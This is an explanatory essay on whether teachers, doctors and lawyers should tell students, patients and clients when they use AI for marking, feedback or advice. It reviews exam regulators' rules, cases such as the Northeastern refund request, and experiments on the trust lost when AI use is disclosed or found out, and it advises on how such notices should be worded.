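Teachers have no close equivalent to Rule 1.4, which requires American lawyers to explain their work to clients. Exam regulators control who may mark national exams, universities write their own AI policies, and teachers mostly decide for themselves what to tell students about ordinary schoolwork. What a student should be told depends on whether the student is relying on the teacher for a grade, feedback, or teaching that somebody has paid for.

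### Grades, feedback and paid teaching

The mark of 58 is a decision that kept the student out of the advanced course. The student can no longer improve the essay, only challenge the mark. To do that, the student needs a decision notice that explains what the program did, what the teacher did and how to ask for a second reading. The notice should arrive no later than the mark, while there is still time to appeal.

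Students use the margin comments on one essay when they write the next, so if a model wrote a comment and it is wrong, the student may learn the mistake. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which an automated grader accepted some wrong answers. Students were less likely to suspect an error when the grader had marked them right, and they learned less as a result. A notice that AI was used gives students a reason to question a comment, particularly if it identifies which comments the teacher checked.

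Students also take feedback as a sign that someone is following their progress. The University of Surrey's *AI could undermine meaningful learning unless feedback stays rooted in connection* reports on researchers who argue that feedback is a continuing dialogue, not just a set of comments. A comment such as "Your argument is clearer than last term" means little if nobody remembers last term's essay.

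The fair-dealing argument applies more clearly to a university course, because students pay for it and may choose it because of who teaches it. A notice about AI-made teaching materials is most useful while students can still drop the course without paying for it, so the course description is a better place for it than the bottom of a slide.

### The Northeastern refund request

In February 2025, Ella Stapleton, a senior at Northeastern University in Boston, found an instruction to ChatGPT in the lecture notes for her organizational behavior class. *College Professors Are Turning to ChatGPT to Generate Course Materials* reports that the instruction began "expand on all areas" (Shibu, 2025). Stapleton also found a stray "ChatGPT" citation (Fortune, 2025).

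Stapleton objected partly because the professor relied on AI while forbidding his students to use it, as she explained in *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Boston Globe. She filed a formal complaint with the business school about the undisclosed AI use and other aspects of his teaching, and asked for a refund of her tuition for the class, more than $8,000.

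The professor, Rick Arrowood, admitted using several AI tools and accepted that professors should be open about it. He said he had put the materials online as a resource and had not taught from them in class, according to The Huntington News, which covers Northeastern. He hadn't noticed the errors in them. The university refused the refund in May.

That refusal settled one student's complaint but set no legal precedent. A lawsuit would have been difficult because American courts generally decline to judge whether teaching was good enough, though they are more willing to enforce specific promises. In *Ross v. Creighton University* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected a student athlete's claim of "educational malpractice" but let him argue that the university had broken a promise to provide tutoring. By the same reasoning, a student would have a better case if the course description had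 promised that the professor would personally write the materials or mark the essays.

The New York Times also described a student at Southern New Hampshire University who found her professor's exchange with ChatGPT pasted into the comments on her essay. The professor had asked ChatGPT for some nice feedback to give her. The professor told the student that she had read the essay and used ChatGPT as a guide. The student could not check this, and the exchange gave her good reason to doubt it.

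### Who may mark an exam

In September 2023, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, told organisations that award qualifications that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work (Ofqual, 2024). Its rules require human judgment in marking, and it was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and the difficulty of seeing how an AI reached a mark. Ofqual updated the policy in July 2026, but its approach "remains the same", according to the notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

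Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person, and that this rule also applies when a school or college marks work for one of Gateway's qualifications. It probably doesn't apply to an ordinary class essay that only decides who takes an advanced course.

Ofqual has not settled how much a human must do when AI is used in marking. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for the regulator, discusses several hypothetical arrangements in which AI is the main marker. People might re-mark every script, re-mark only some, or only monitor the statistics. Under the last arrangement, nobody would read a particular student's answer, though the exam board could still claim human oversight. Williamson considers AI more promising for checking human markers' work than as the main marker.

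Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. Students can now request a second human review, but he thought appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had marked first (Sky News, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026).

In Texas, an automated engine gives the first score to written answers on the state's STAAR tests, and at least 25 percent then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. Officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. In the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises the state on testing, disputes the idea that staff casually paste answers into ChatGPT.

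Schools can ask for a human to rescore an answer, but they pay $50 if the score doesn't change, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR and AI*. When Dallas requested thousands of rescores, about a third of the scores went up. Districts have little reason to send in scores they think are right or too high, so that share isn't the engine's general error rate. The fee also discourages requests. A district that sent in 1,000 answers and got 667 back unchanged would owe about $33,000.

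Since December 2025 the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays in its reading tests when a student is within one point of the next performance level. This helps families who would not have known to request a rescore.

People who know the students can also catch errors that the scoring system misses. Massachusetts had to correct the scores of about 1,400 state test essays in 2025 after a fault in its AI scoring. A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem when she read her students' essays and saw that the scores made no sense.

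### Why students must disclose and teachers often need not

For work outside exams, education ministries have mostly given advice. In June 2025 England's Department for Education published training materials that support using AI for low-stakes marking, such as quizzes and homework, as long as teachers check the results. The US Department of Education, in its July 2025 guidance on paying for AI with federal money, also wants educators to stay in charge and the tools to be transparent.

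Ofqual's rule against using AI as the sole marker doesn't require anyone to tell a student that AI helped a human marker. The rules for students are much stricter. According to Ofqual's *GCSE, level 1 and 2 results 2026 at a glance*, a student who uses AI to generate coursework without disclosing it is cheating and can lose the whole qualification.

The usual reason for the difference is that coursework is evidence of what the student can do, and that evidence is false if a model wrote the work. A lecture handout is not meant to prove anything about the lecturer. Teachers also know the subject well enough to correct a model's mistakes, while students are still learning it. Professors told The New York Times that AI also helped them with heavy workloads and improved their teaching.

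These are good reasons for letting teachers use AI more freely than students, but weaker reasons for not telling students about it, especially when AI is used for marking. A mark under a teacher's name implies that she judged the essay, much as a student's name on coursework implies that the student wrote it. Arrowood's notes also show that an expert who could correct a model's mistakes may not look for them.

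Some universities also place duties on staff. Northeastern's AI policy, which was new when Stapleton's case became public, requires attribution when AI is used and a check that the output is accurate and appropriate. Attribution would have let Stapleton know that AI was used in the notes. Southern New Hampshire University tells its faculty not to let tools such as ChatGPT replace genuine human feedback. This rule protects even students who never read a notice, but a student who suspects a breach has to find evidence, such as a prompt left in by accident.

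### Experiments with labelled feedback

Students tend to rate feedback lower when they think a machine wrote it, though not in every study. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, showed 91 psychology undergraduates feedback from AI, from human teaching assistants, and from both together. The students rated the feedback before and after learning its source. Once they knew the source, they found the AI feedback less genuine, but their ratings of the jointly produced feedback did not fall.

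That result is encouraging for teachers who want to disclose joint work, but in the joint feedback, a human wrote the comments and AI improved them. The model may have written the first version of the student's five comments, and "AI helped me with this feedback" would describe both cases.

In *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, Yu (2026) gave 52 advanced learners of Chinese the same AI feedback on an essay and told half of them that an experienced teacher had written it. Those students rated the feedback slightly better on most measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) had 27 students rate the same human tutor under a human label and an AI label, and also found no significant differences after correction.

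Students' revisions didn't follow their ratings of the feedback. Yu's AI-label group made an average of 11 text replacements, compared with 7.6. Yu suggests that students feel freer to experiment when no teacher is judging them. This difference is tentative, because it would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four types of revision. The students were also revising someone else's essay, and Yu counted their changes without grading the result.

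For *AI, Expert or Peer?*, Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) gave 273 trainee teachers in Germany one feedback message each, written by an expert, a fellow student or a language model, and asked them to guess the source. Only 36 percent of those who got the model's feedback guessed correctly, close to the one in three expected by chance. They rated it higher when they thought a human had written it. But how much of the advice they used was significantly associated only with the quality of the feedback, not with who they thought had written it.

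Falsely labelling feedback as human may be worse than honestly labelling it as AI. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) had 148 adults recruited online complete a coding tutorial. Everyone's feedback came from the same model, but 50 people were told that it came from a human teaching assistant. Those who didn't reject this claim worked for an average of 948 seconds per module, compared with 741 for people who got AI-labelled feedback after the same delay. The difference did not meet the stricter threshold they had set in advance.

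Twenty-three of the 50 people told that their feedback came from a human didn't believe it. They wrote simpler programs than people who knew they were getting AI feedback, and 26 percent of them reported skimming the comments, compared with 7 to 10 percent in the other groups. Morris and Maes couldn't assign people to disbelieve, so something else about the sceptics may explain these differences. Students who know their teacher would probably believe her more readily, at least until one of them found an AI prompt left in her comments.

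Whether students learn more is harder to establish. In Liu and Shi (2026), *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, 287 undergraduates revised an essay after receiving AI feedback, a teacher's feedback or none. Those who received feedback knew its source. Revised essays averaged 54.7 points out of 100 with AI feedback, 54.6 with the teacher's and 48.3 with none. Students reported more interest in the task with the teacher's feedback (5.16 on a seven-point scale) than with AI feedback (4.90).

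Every group's revised essays scored lower than its first drafts, so the feedback limited a decline. Liu and Shi attribute the decline to a shorter writing period at the end of a long session and the lack of a reward for quality. The comments themselves also differed between the groups, so the study compares two sources of feedback as well as two labels. One revision is little evidence of what students would learn over a term.

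A fuller explanation of AI grading improves students' opinion of its accuracy but not their willingness to be graded by it on a test, which matters more. Orgill and colleagues told 155 computing students that AI would grade a practice exercise. They gave 81 of them further details, including how accurate the grader had been on real students' answers and what to do if it seemed wrong. This group rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 0.59 for the others, but was no more willing to let it grade a test. That is reasonable, since a grading mistake has more serious consequences on a test than in a practice exercise.

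### When the student appeals the 58

Suppose the grading program proposes 58 and the teacher accepts it. The student, two marks short of the advanced course, appeals.

| When | What the student should be told |
|---|---|
| When the teacher sets the essay | A program will propose marks, the teacher will read every essay and decide, and students can ask for a second reading |
| With the mark | The program proposed 58, what the teacher did before accepting it, who wrote the comments, and the deadline for an appeal |
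| On appeal | The program's original mark and reasons, anything the teacher changed, and whether she saw the 58 before she read the essay |

The early notice lets students and parents raise objections before anyone has a mark to defend. It also commits the teacher to reading the essays. If she then accepts the mark of 58 without reading the essay, she has to say so in the notice that comes with the mark, and she would do better to read the essay first. In the EU, schools will generally have to give students a decision notice from December 2027.

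If the student appeals, he or she is entitled to expect reasons that refer to the essay and the marking criteria. The teacher shouldn't simply ask the program to justify the mark, because Williamson warns that methods for explaining an AI's marks can be misleading. If the teacher cannot explain the 58 without the program's help, she probably didn't judge the essay herself.

A different teacher should do the second reading without seeing the 58, since automation bias could affect the second reader as easily as the first. Running the program again is no substitute, because generative models don't necessarily give the same essay the same mark twice. A second score of 61 would show only that the first was unreliable.

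Human marks are uncertain too. Liu and Shi estimated a standard error of about 5 points for a single essay, even after averaging the scores of two trained markers. If the school's marking were equally precise, an essay marked 58 would have roughly a one-in-three chance of deserving 60 or more. The school could follow Texas and have a teacher reread every essay just below the boundary. Otherwise, second readings will go mainly to students who know that a program proposed their mark, or whose parents know how to appeal.

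## How people react when they are told, and when they find out

People usually rate professionals or their messages lower when the professionals disclose AI use. In experiments with patients and clients, this trust penalty ranges from barely noticeable to large. It seems to be larger when people discover AI use that nobody had told them about.

### Separating the text from the label

Suppose a clinic sends half its patients AI replies labelled as AI, sends the other half replies written by doctors, and asks everyone for a rating. If the doctors score higher, the clinic can't tell whether patients disliked the AI's writing or just the label. Researchers separate these effects by varying the true author and the stated author independently, so some participants read a doctor's reply labelled as AI and others read an AI reply labelled as a doctor's. They can then measure the effect of the label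 by comparing ratings of the same reply under different labels, and the effect of the content by comparing different replies under the same label.

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. In late 2023 the participants rated replies to three invented messages: a refill request, a question about a drug's side effects, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote one set of replies as they usually would. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote the other set, which physicians checked and barely changed. Each reply carried a human label, an AI label or no label.

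The AI's text scored 0.30 points higher than the physicians' on a five-point satisfaction scale, regardless of the label. It scored 0.43 points higher on how cared for people felt. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 points compared with no label, whoever had written the text.

Cavalier and colleagues found no interaction between text and label, meaning that the AI label lowered scores about as much for the AI's text as for a physician's. The two effects can therefore be added. An AI reply labeled as AI should score 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 points above a physician's reply with no label, and 0.17 points above one with a human label. These figures are approximate, because the survey may have been too small to detect an interaction. They still suggest that a clinic could start using AI drafts, tell its patients, and have slightly more satisfied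 patients than before.

Part of that advantage probably came from length, since the AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed than those physicians normally write. The drop in scores caused by the AI label did not differ significantly between types of question, such as a refill request and a message about possible cancer. Replies labeled as human-written did not score significantly better than unlabeled ones, perhaps because people assume a human author unless told otherwise.

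In a follow-up survey, 893 of the participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI use. The most popular, with 33 percent of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." This wording doesn't mention AI, and it would be false if Dr. T. had only pressed "send". The 71-year-old who asked about dizziness would take it to mean that her doctor had thought about the answer.

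The content mattered even more in an experiment by Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* They took 65 medical questions from a Reddit forum where physicians answer strangers, and paired each with a physician's answer and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 US adults read one answer and rated it from 1 to 5. The table gives the average trust ratings.

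| Who wrote the answer | Labelled as a physician's | Labelled as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| A physician | 3.12 | 2.76 |

Readers rated both texts 0.36 points higher when they were labelled as a physician's, and they rated ChatGPT's text 0.82 points higher than the physician's under either label. They gave the highest rating to ChatGPT's text under a physician's name, which is what a patient gets when her doctor sends an AI draft without telling her AI was used. But when both texts were labelled correctly, readers still trusted ChatGPT's more than the physician's.

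The physicians on the forum were answering strangers, and research assistants who didn't know who had written each answer judged the physicians' answers far more hurried than ChatGPT's. A patient's own doctor might well do better. The experiment may also overstate the effect of the label, because Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't correctly recall afterwards which author the label had named. Real patients often overlook a notice, in which case it can't change their trust.

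One participant in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) trusted human professionals more than AI because they have a moral and professional obligation not to misinform people. That is a good reason to trust a doctor who has checked an AI's answer, but not one who sent it without reading it.

### What the professional loses

People who are told that AI was involved in a message may accept it but think less of its sender. In an experiment by Rae, summarised in *LLM or Human?* (2026), an AI label didn't change how much people trusted the quality of a text, but it made the creator seem less qualified and less hard-working.

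Doctors who disclose that they use AI face a similar penalty. For *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed fictional advertisements for family doctors to 1,276 US adults. Some advertisements didn't mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 out of 5 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. Ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy were 0.14 to 0.28 points lower when the advertisement mentioned AI.

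Reactions didn't differ significantly among the three kinds of AI use. Even AI for paperwork put some patients off, which is some evidence against the view that patients object only when AI replaces a doctor's judgment. But they were told so little that they may have imagined a doctor who relied on AI for everything.

Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, ran a similar test with 1,030 US adults. Doctors whose advertisements said they used AI for diagnosis and treatment did worse on all ten measures than doctors who said they never used it. For example, participants were less willing to follow those doctors' treatment plans and would not travel as far to see them.

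This study wasn't a strict replication because it compared doctors who use AI with doctors who renounce it, and renouncing AI may itself attract patients. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) also included a description that didn't mention AI. In that study, 1,762 US adults rated their intention to seek help from a doctor on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.50 when the description didn't mention AI, 0.63 when it said the doctor didn't use AI, and 0.34 when it said the doctor used AI moderately. Disclosing moderate use therefore lowered the average by 0.16 compared with not mentioning AI. The gap between doctors who used AI moderately and those who didn't use it was 0.29, but nearly half of that came from the higher rating for renouncing AI.

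It is unclear whether the penalty will fade as people get used to AI. Chen and Cui found a smaller penalty among people who used AI often. In the 2026 experiment, however, it was larger among participants under 45, who may be more familiar with AI and its faults. This result was exploratory and needs confirmation.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, from 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that he used AI for grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed its output.

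In a blog post on this research, Glessmer (2025) adds that students had less trust in a teacher who used AI than in one who had a teaching assistant do the grading. A teaching assistant also replaces the teacher's judgment, so delegation alone does not explain the difference. Like the senior mentor in Cohen's example, an assistant is a person with relevant training.

Glessmer also quotes Schilke and Reimann's finding that people trusted a human who used AI even less than an AI doing the same task alone, so the penalty can't be just a dislike of AI. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), by the same two researchers, attributes it to doubts about legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. Disclosure makes people seem less committed to their role, their work less typical of it, and the result less authentically theirs. If this is right, more accurate AI won't remove the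 penalty by itself. Wider use might reduce it by making AI seem normal, but a client could still think a lawyer who uses AI is taking the easy way out.

### Legal advice with and without a label

Researchers have studied lawyers' clients much less than patients. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, gave 100 UK adults 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, half with a lawyer's answer and half with ChatGPT's. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer, and half of them saw who had written it.

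People who weren't told the source gave ChatGPT's advice a score of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. People who were told gave them 7.42 and 7.30. Both scores were higher with labels, but the lawyers' rose more, so ChatGPT no longer had a significant lead. This comparison is tentative because different people saw the labelled and unlabelled answers. A second experiment, with 78 people, again found a preference for ChatGPT's unlabelled advice. In a third, 110 people told the two sources apart better than chance.

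Confidence in advice is a poor guide to whether it is right. In one of the questions, a council told a homeowner that he couldn't build a coloured metal fence. ChatGPT advised him to comply. A lawyer pointed out that the planning rules limit a fence's height but not its colour or material, unless the property has special protection, so he might not need permission. In another question, a tenant could lose half his deposit by acting on advice like ChatGPT's.

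Schneiders and colleagues compared a lawyer with a chatbot, whereas the tenant's letter is an example of mediated use. In a newer trial that is closer to his case, reported in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Legal Decision-Making*, Tang gave 356 people a case summary from a law firm. The firm said that it had used no AI, that it had used AI, that it had used AI without human oversight, or that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Tang also asked what people would pay for such services, but had not yet analysed the answers.

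### When disclosure does no harm

Disclosure can leave trust unchanged, or even raise it, when the professional visibly keeps the decision. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In the second of two experiments, with 570 participants, the AI either only highlighted features in pictures of the retina or also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor viewed its output either alongside the pictures or after first assessing them alone.

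| What the doctor used | Average trust in the decision, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 |
| AI highlights, seen with the pictures | 5.51 |
| AI highlights, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 |
| AI diagnosis, seen with the pictures | 4.87 |
| AI diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 |

Both kinds of highlighting significantly raised trust compared with no AI. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust, but only if the doctor hadn't formed a view first. Participants said they feared that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, a reasonable fear given the evidence on automation bias. The participants were about 25 years old on average, and many were students, so the 71-year-old might react differently.

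This seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that mentioning human review doesn't remove the penalty. But a review can consist of a single click, whereas participants in Schaffernak and colleagues' experiment read that the doctor had made an assessment before seeing the AI's output.

AI can also raise trust when it checks a professional's work. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. When an AI monitored the scan automatically, participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71, compared with 4.61 when he checked his work against a reference book. When he had to ask the AI for help, the rating was 4.99, not significantly different from the rating with the book. The AI in the video was never wrong and the technician wasn't making a diagnosis, so the result may not apply to a doctor who uses AI to draft advice.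 In comparable data on academic advisers, AI did not significantly change perceived expertise.

### When people find out

Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party reduced trust more than either voluntary or mandatory disclosure did. This is unsurprising, since exposure reveals the AI use and also makes the professional look dishonest.

In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of the online peer-support service Koko, announced that about 4,000 people had received mental health support messages written with help from GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Humans supervised the drafts. Morris said people rated these messages higher than ones humans wrote alone, and that response times halved. But "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work," he wrote, and Koko withdrew the feature.

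Many readers took the announcement to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without their knowledge. Morris denied any deception and said that people had opted in. The announcement is weak evidence of how people react when they find out, because it gave no figures for how ratings changed once people knew. It describes the same two effects that Cavalier and colleagues measured, but at Koko the label apparently cancelled the whole gain. This could be because people seeking emotional support want both a well-written message and someone who cares about them.

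In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a report that had cost the Australian government about A$440,000. The report examined a system that automatically penalises people on welfare who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned. The government department that commissioned the work said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

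The department would have had reason to complain about the invented sources even if Deloitte had disclosed its use of AI from the start, so the refund doesn't isolate the effect of being found out. But disclosure might have led someone to check the references before publication.

Careless mistakes revealed the use of AI at Deloitte and in the lecture notes at Northeastern University. A professional who removes stray prompts and checks citations may never be caught. The University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use* reports on research that found people generally don't suspect AI in everyday emails, texts and profiles. Andras Molnar, one of the researchers, thinks academics live in a bubble because they are used to looking for AI.

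### Suspicion of humans who don't use AI

Some people do suspect AI, and they can be wrong. In *Are you an AI?* (2026), Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues studied 75,777 WhatsApp chats with a crisis helpline in India. Trained human counsellors conducted all of the chats, and the helpline prohibited unsanctioned AI use during them. Clients still suspected AI in 0.8 percent of chats in June 2024 and 2.6 percent in March 2025.

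Clients often suspected they were talking to an AI when a counsellor left a question unanswered, repeated phrases, replied impersonally or took a long time. Busy human counsellors do all of these things, especially when they handle several chats at once or follow a safety script. About a fifth of the 1,157 suspicious clients said they didn't want AI, and only two said they would prefer it.

In 975 of these chats, the counsellor reassured the client, for example by saying that no AI was involved, and 82 percent of those clients became less suspicious or moved on. In the other 182 chats, the counsellor steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering. Only 48 percent of those clients moved on, while the rest kept asking, got frustrated or left. Counsellors may have avoided the question more often with clients who were already upset, so the difference doesn't prove that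 reassurance works. A counsellor who was using AI drafts could not honestly have said that no AI was involved.

The count has limits. Shah and colleagues used a language model to find and classify the chats in which clients voiced suspicion. Some of those clients may have been reacting to the helpline's automated opening messages, and a few counsellors may have used AI secretly. The count also excludes clients who suspected AI but didn't mention it.

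People can think worse of someone they suspect of using AI, whether or not the suspicion is correct. *Generative AI as Third Agent* describes an experiment on AI-suggested replies, in which people judged a conversation partner less cooperative when they thought the partner was using AI. When they didn't know about the AI, its replies made the partner seem more cooperative. Schneiders and colleagues mention a similar finding that people distrusted Airbnb hosts whose profiles they believed AI had written, particularly when human and AI profiles appeared side by side.

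Undisclosed AI use can hurt professionals who write everything themselves, because clients can't tell them apart from those who don't. If clients could rely on getting a notice whenever AI was used, they could trust that a human had written any message without one.

### What imagined consultations can show about real ones

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short invented situations that participants imagine themselves in. Because participants are randomly assigned, vignettes are good at showing that a label causes ratings to fall, but much worse at showing how far they would fall among real patients and clients.

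In real life, people know more about the professional than participants in these studies do. The doctors in the advertisements were strangers, and Schaffernak and colleagues deliberately set their consultations in unfamiliar clinics. The woman with dizziness may have seen her doctor for ten years, so one sentence about AI would affect her opinion less. Vignettes also make the label hard to miss. The 2026 advertisement study displayed each advertisement for 20 seconds before the questions appeared, while a real notice might be a line at the bottom of a message.

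Both differences suggest that vignettes exaggerate the penalty, but participants in a vignette also have nothing at stake. Someone waiting to hear whether a scan shows cancer could react far more strongly to an AI label than a volunteer imagining the same situation.

People's behaviour may also differ from their ratings of a message. In a field experiment published in 2019, Luo, Tong and colleagues had chatbots or human workers make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company in China. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers, but disclosing the chatbot at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80 percent. Those bots were far cruder than current ones, and refusing a sales call is easier than leaving a doctor. Still, the result shows that a notice can change behaviour much more than the small differences in satisfaction at Duke would suggest.

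Medicine lacks a comparable trial. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* calls for studies that randomly assign physicians or clinics to AI-supported messaging and measure patients' trust and whether they follow advice. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* suggests also recording how often patients ask follow-up questions or seek confirmation.

Those measures matter because a loss of trust isn't always bad. If a notice led the 71-year-old to ask whether her doctor had seen the record of her fall, her question might register as lost trust in a survey, but prompting such questions is the purpose of the notice. In an experiment in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod and Cools, 2026), a one-line notice about AI similarly led news readers to check sources more often, without lowering their trust or the number who subscribed.

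A notice is less useful if it makes people doubt good and bad advice equally. Few of these experiments tested whether a label helps people notice errors. In the Duke experiment, physicians had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so participants who trusted the labelled replies less were not protecting themselves from inaccurate advice.

### Whether the penalty is a reason to hide AI use

For a professional who cares only about her reputation, whether to disclose AI use depends on the chance of discovery. If being found out would lose her twice as much trust as disclosing, hiding AI use preserves more trust on average as long as the chance of discovery is below one half. The chance for any single message is probably far lower, since most people don't suspect AI and can't reliably recognise it.

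However, the risk of discovery grows with use. If each AI-written message had a 1 percent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of 100 would be 63 percent. One discovery can also make the client wonder which earlier messages a human wrote, and other clients can learn of it through the press. Schilke and Reimann conclude in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that being upfront may be the better policy in the end.

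How much a professional gains by hiding AI also depends on what she would disclose. A clinic that labels its AI replies loses about 0.09 points of satisfaction, less than a third of what the AI's text added at Duke, so it gains little by staying silent. A doctor trying to attract new patients has more to lose by disclosing. In Chen and Cui's experiment, she would do best by claiming never to use AI, so a dishonest doctor has a reason to lie as well as to keep quiet.

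Schilke and Reimann warn in their 2026 paper that the penalty can encourage people to hide their use of AI, and that it falls on those who follow disclosure rules even when their work is just as good. A legal duty to disclose wouldn't remove the penalty, which they also found when disclosure was mandatory. But if every clinic had to give the same notice, an honest one would no longer lose patients to a competitor that used the same software and said nothing. This works only if someone enforces the duty, because otherwise clinics that ignore it gain an even bigger advantage.

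A professional can also reduce the penalty honestly by changing how she works. The woman's doctor could read the question, check the record and decide what to advise before opening the AI's draft, and then say so in her reply. In Schaffernak and colleagues' second experiment, using an AI that suggested a diagnosis did not significantly reduce trust in doctors who made their own assessment first.

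## Writing the notice and testing it

A client should be able to tell from a notice who reached the conclusion and what to do if it seems wrong. The professional writing it has to decide who speaks, what to say about the AI and the human, whom to name as responsible, how the client can reach a person, and when and how often the notice appears.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the July guidelines on Article 50 of the AI Act, give the most detailed official advice on these choices. A doctor who sends an AI-drafted reply doesn't have to follow the rules for chatbots, but most of the advice suits her notice. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code from June, adds an optional EU icon and guidance on placing labels. Its labelling section covers only deepfakes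 and text published on matters of public interest. A clinic could put the icon on a web page about blood-pressure drugs, but on a private reply the patient would learn from it only that AI played some part.

### Who speaks and what the AI did

The notice should come from whoever the client is dealing with. If the doctor signs the reply, she should write the notice in the first person, because "our clinic uses AI" leaves the patient unsure whether her doctor read anything. If software answers the patient, it should identify itself as AI. The European Commission considers the word "assistant" too vague, since assistants can be human, and also warns against human-like pictures. A chat window headed "Anna, your assistant", with a photograph, would have both problems.

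A notice also has to concern the particular message or conversation. The Commission's examples of notices that fail on their own include a line in the terms and conditions, the statement "Services on this website use AI", which is too general, and the statement "this system uses LLMs", which names a technology without explaining what it means for the user.

The choice of verb also matters, because "drafted", "suggested", "ranked" and "corrected the spelling of" describe very different amounts of work, and "AI-assisted" could mean any of them. The wording patients liked best at Duke, which credited "automated tools" with supporting the doctor, is vague in the same way. In Prajod and Cools' experiment on news articles, one notice stated that an AI tool had been used to "add an extra layer to the editing process", and one participant doubted that their mother would know what that meant.

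"AI may have been used" is worse, because a clinic can attach it to every message, including those the doctor wrote alone. Labelling only the AI messages is more informative, but a patient who sees no label can't tell whether the doctor wrote the message or the software failed to add the label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) raises this problem for pictures of faces, and suggests that labelling human work too could reduce the uncertainty. A doctor could label their own messages "I wrote this reply myself, without AI."

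### How "reviewed by your doctor" can mislead

Suppose the doctor opens the draft about dizziness, glances at the first line and presses "send" four seconds later. The notice reads "Reviewed by your doctor," which is arguably true because the doctor did look at the draft. But the patient will probably think the doctor checked the advice against the patient's record, and may worry less about the advice than if the notice had mentioned only the AI.

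For published text, the European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and judgment. The reviewer must at least check the facts, and cursory approval doesn't count. A clinic could adopt that definition internally, but its patients wouldn't know.

Naming what the doctor checked, for example "I checked this against your medicines list and your fall last winter," is better than saying the doctor "reviewed" the draft. A doctor who had only glanced at the draft could not write that without lying. The sentence also helps the patient find gaps, because if the doctor mentions only the medicines, the patient knows to bring up the fall.

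"A doctor oversees our AI system" has a similar problem, because it could be true even if the doctor only attends a quarterly meeting about the system.

The software shouldn't add the doctor's sentence automatically, because the sentence would be false the first time she skipped the check. It could offer her "I checked your record" and "I have not checked your record", with neither selected in advance. A clinic also shouldn't let AI change the advice after she has approved it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a publisher loses the review exemption if AI makes substantive changes after the human review. A clinic that runs approved replies through a tool to make them friendlier could similarly send advice the doctor never saw.

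### Who is responsible and how to reach them

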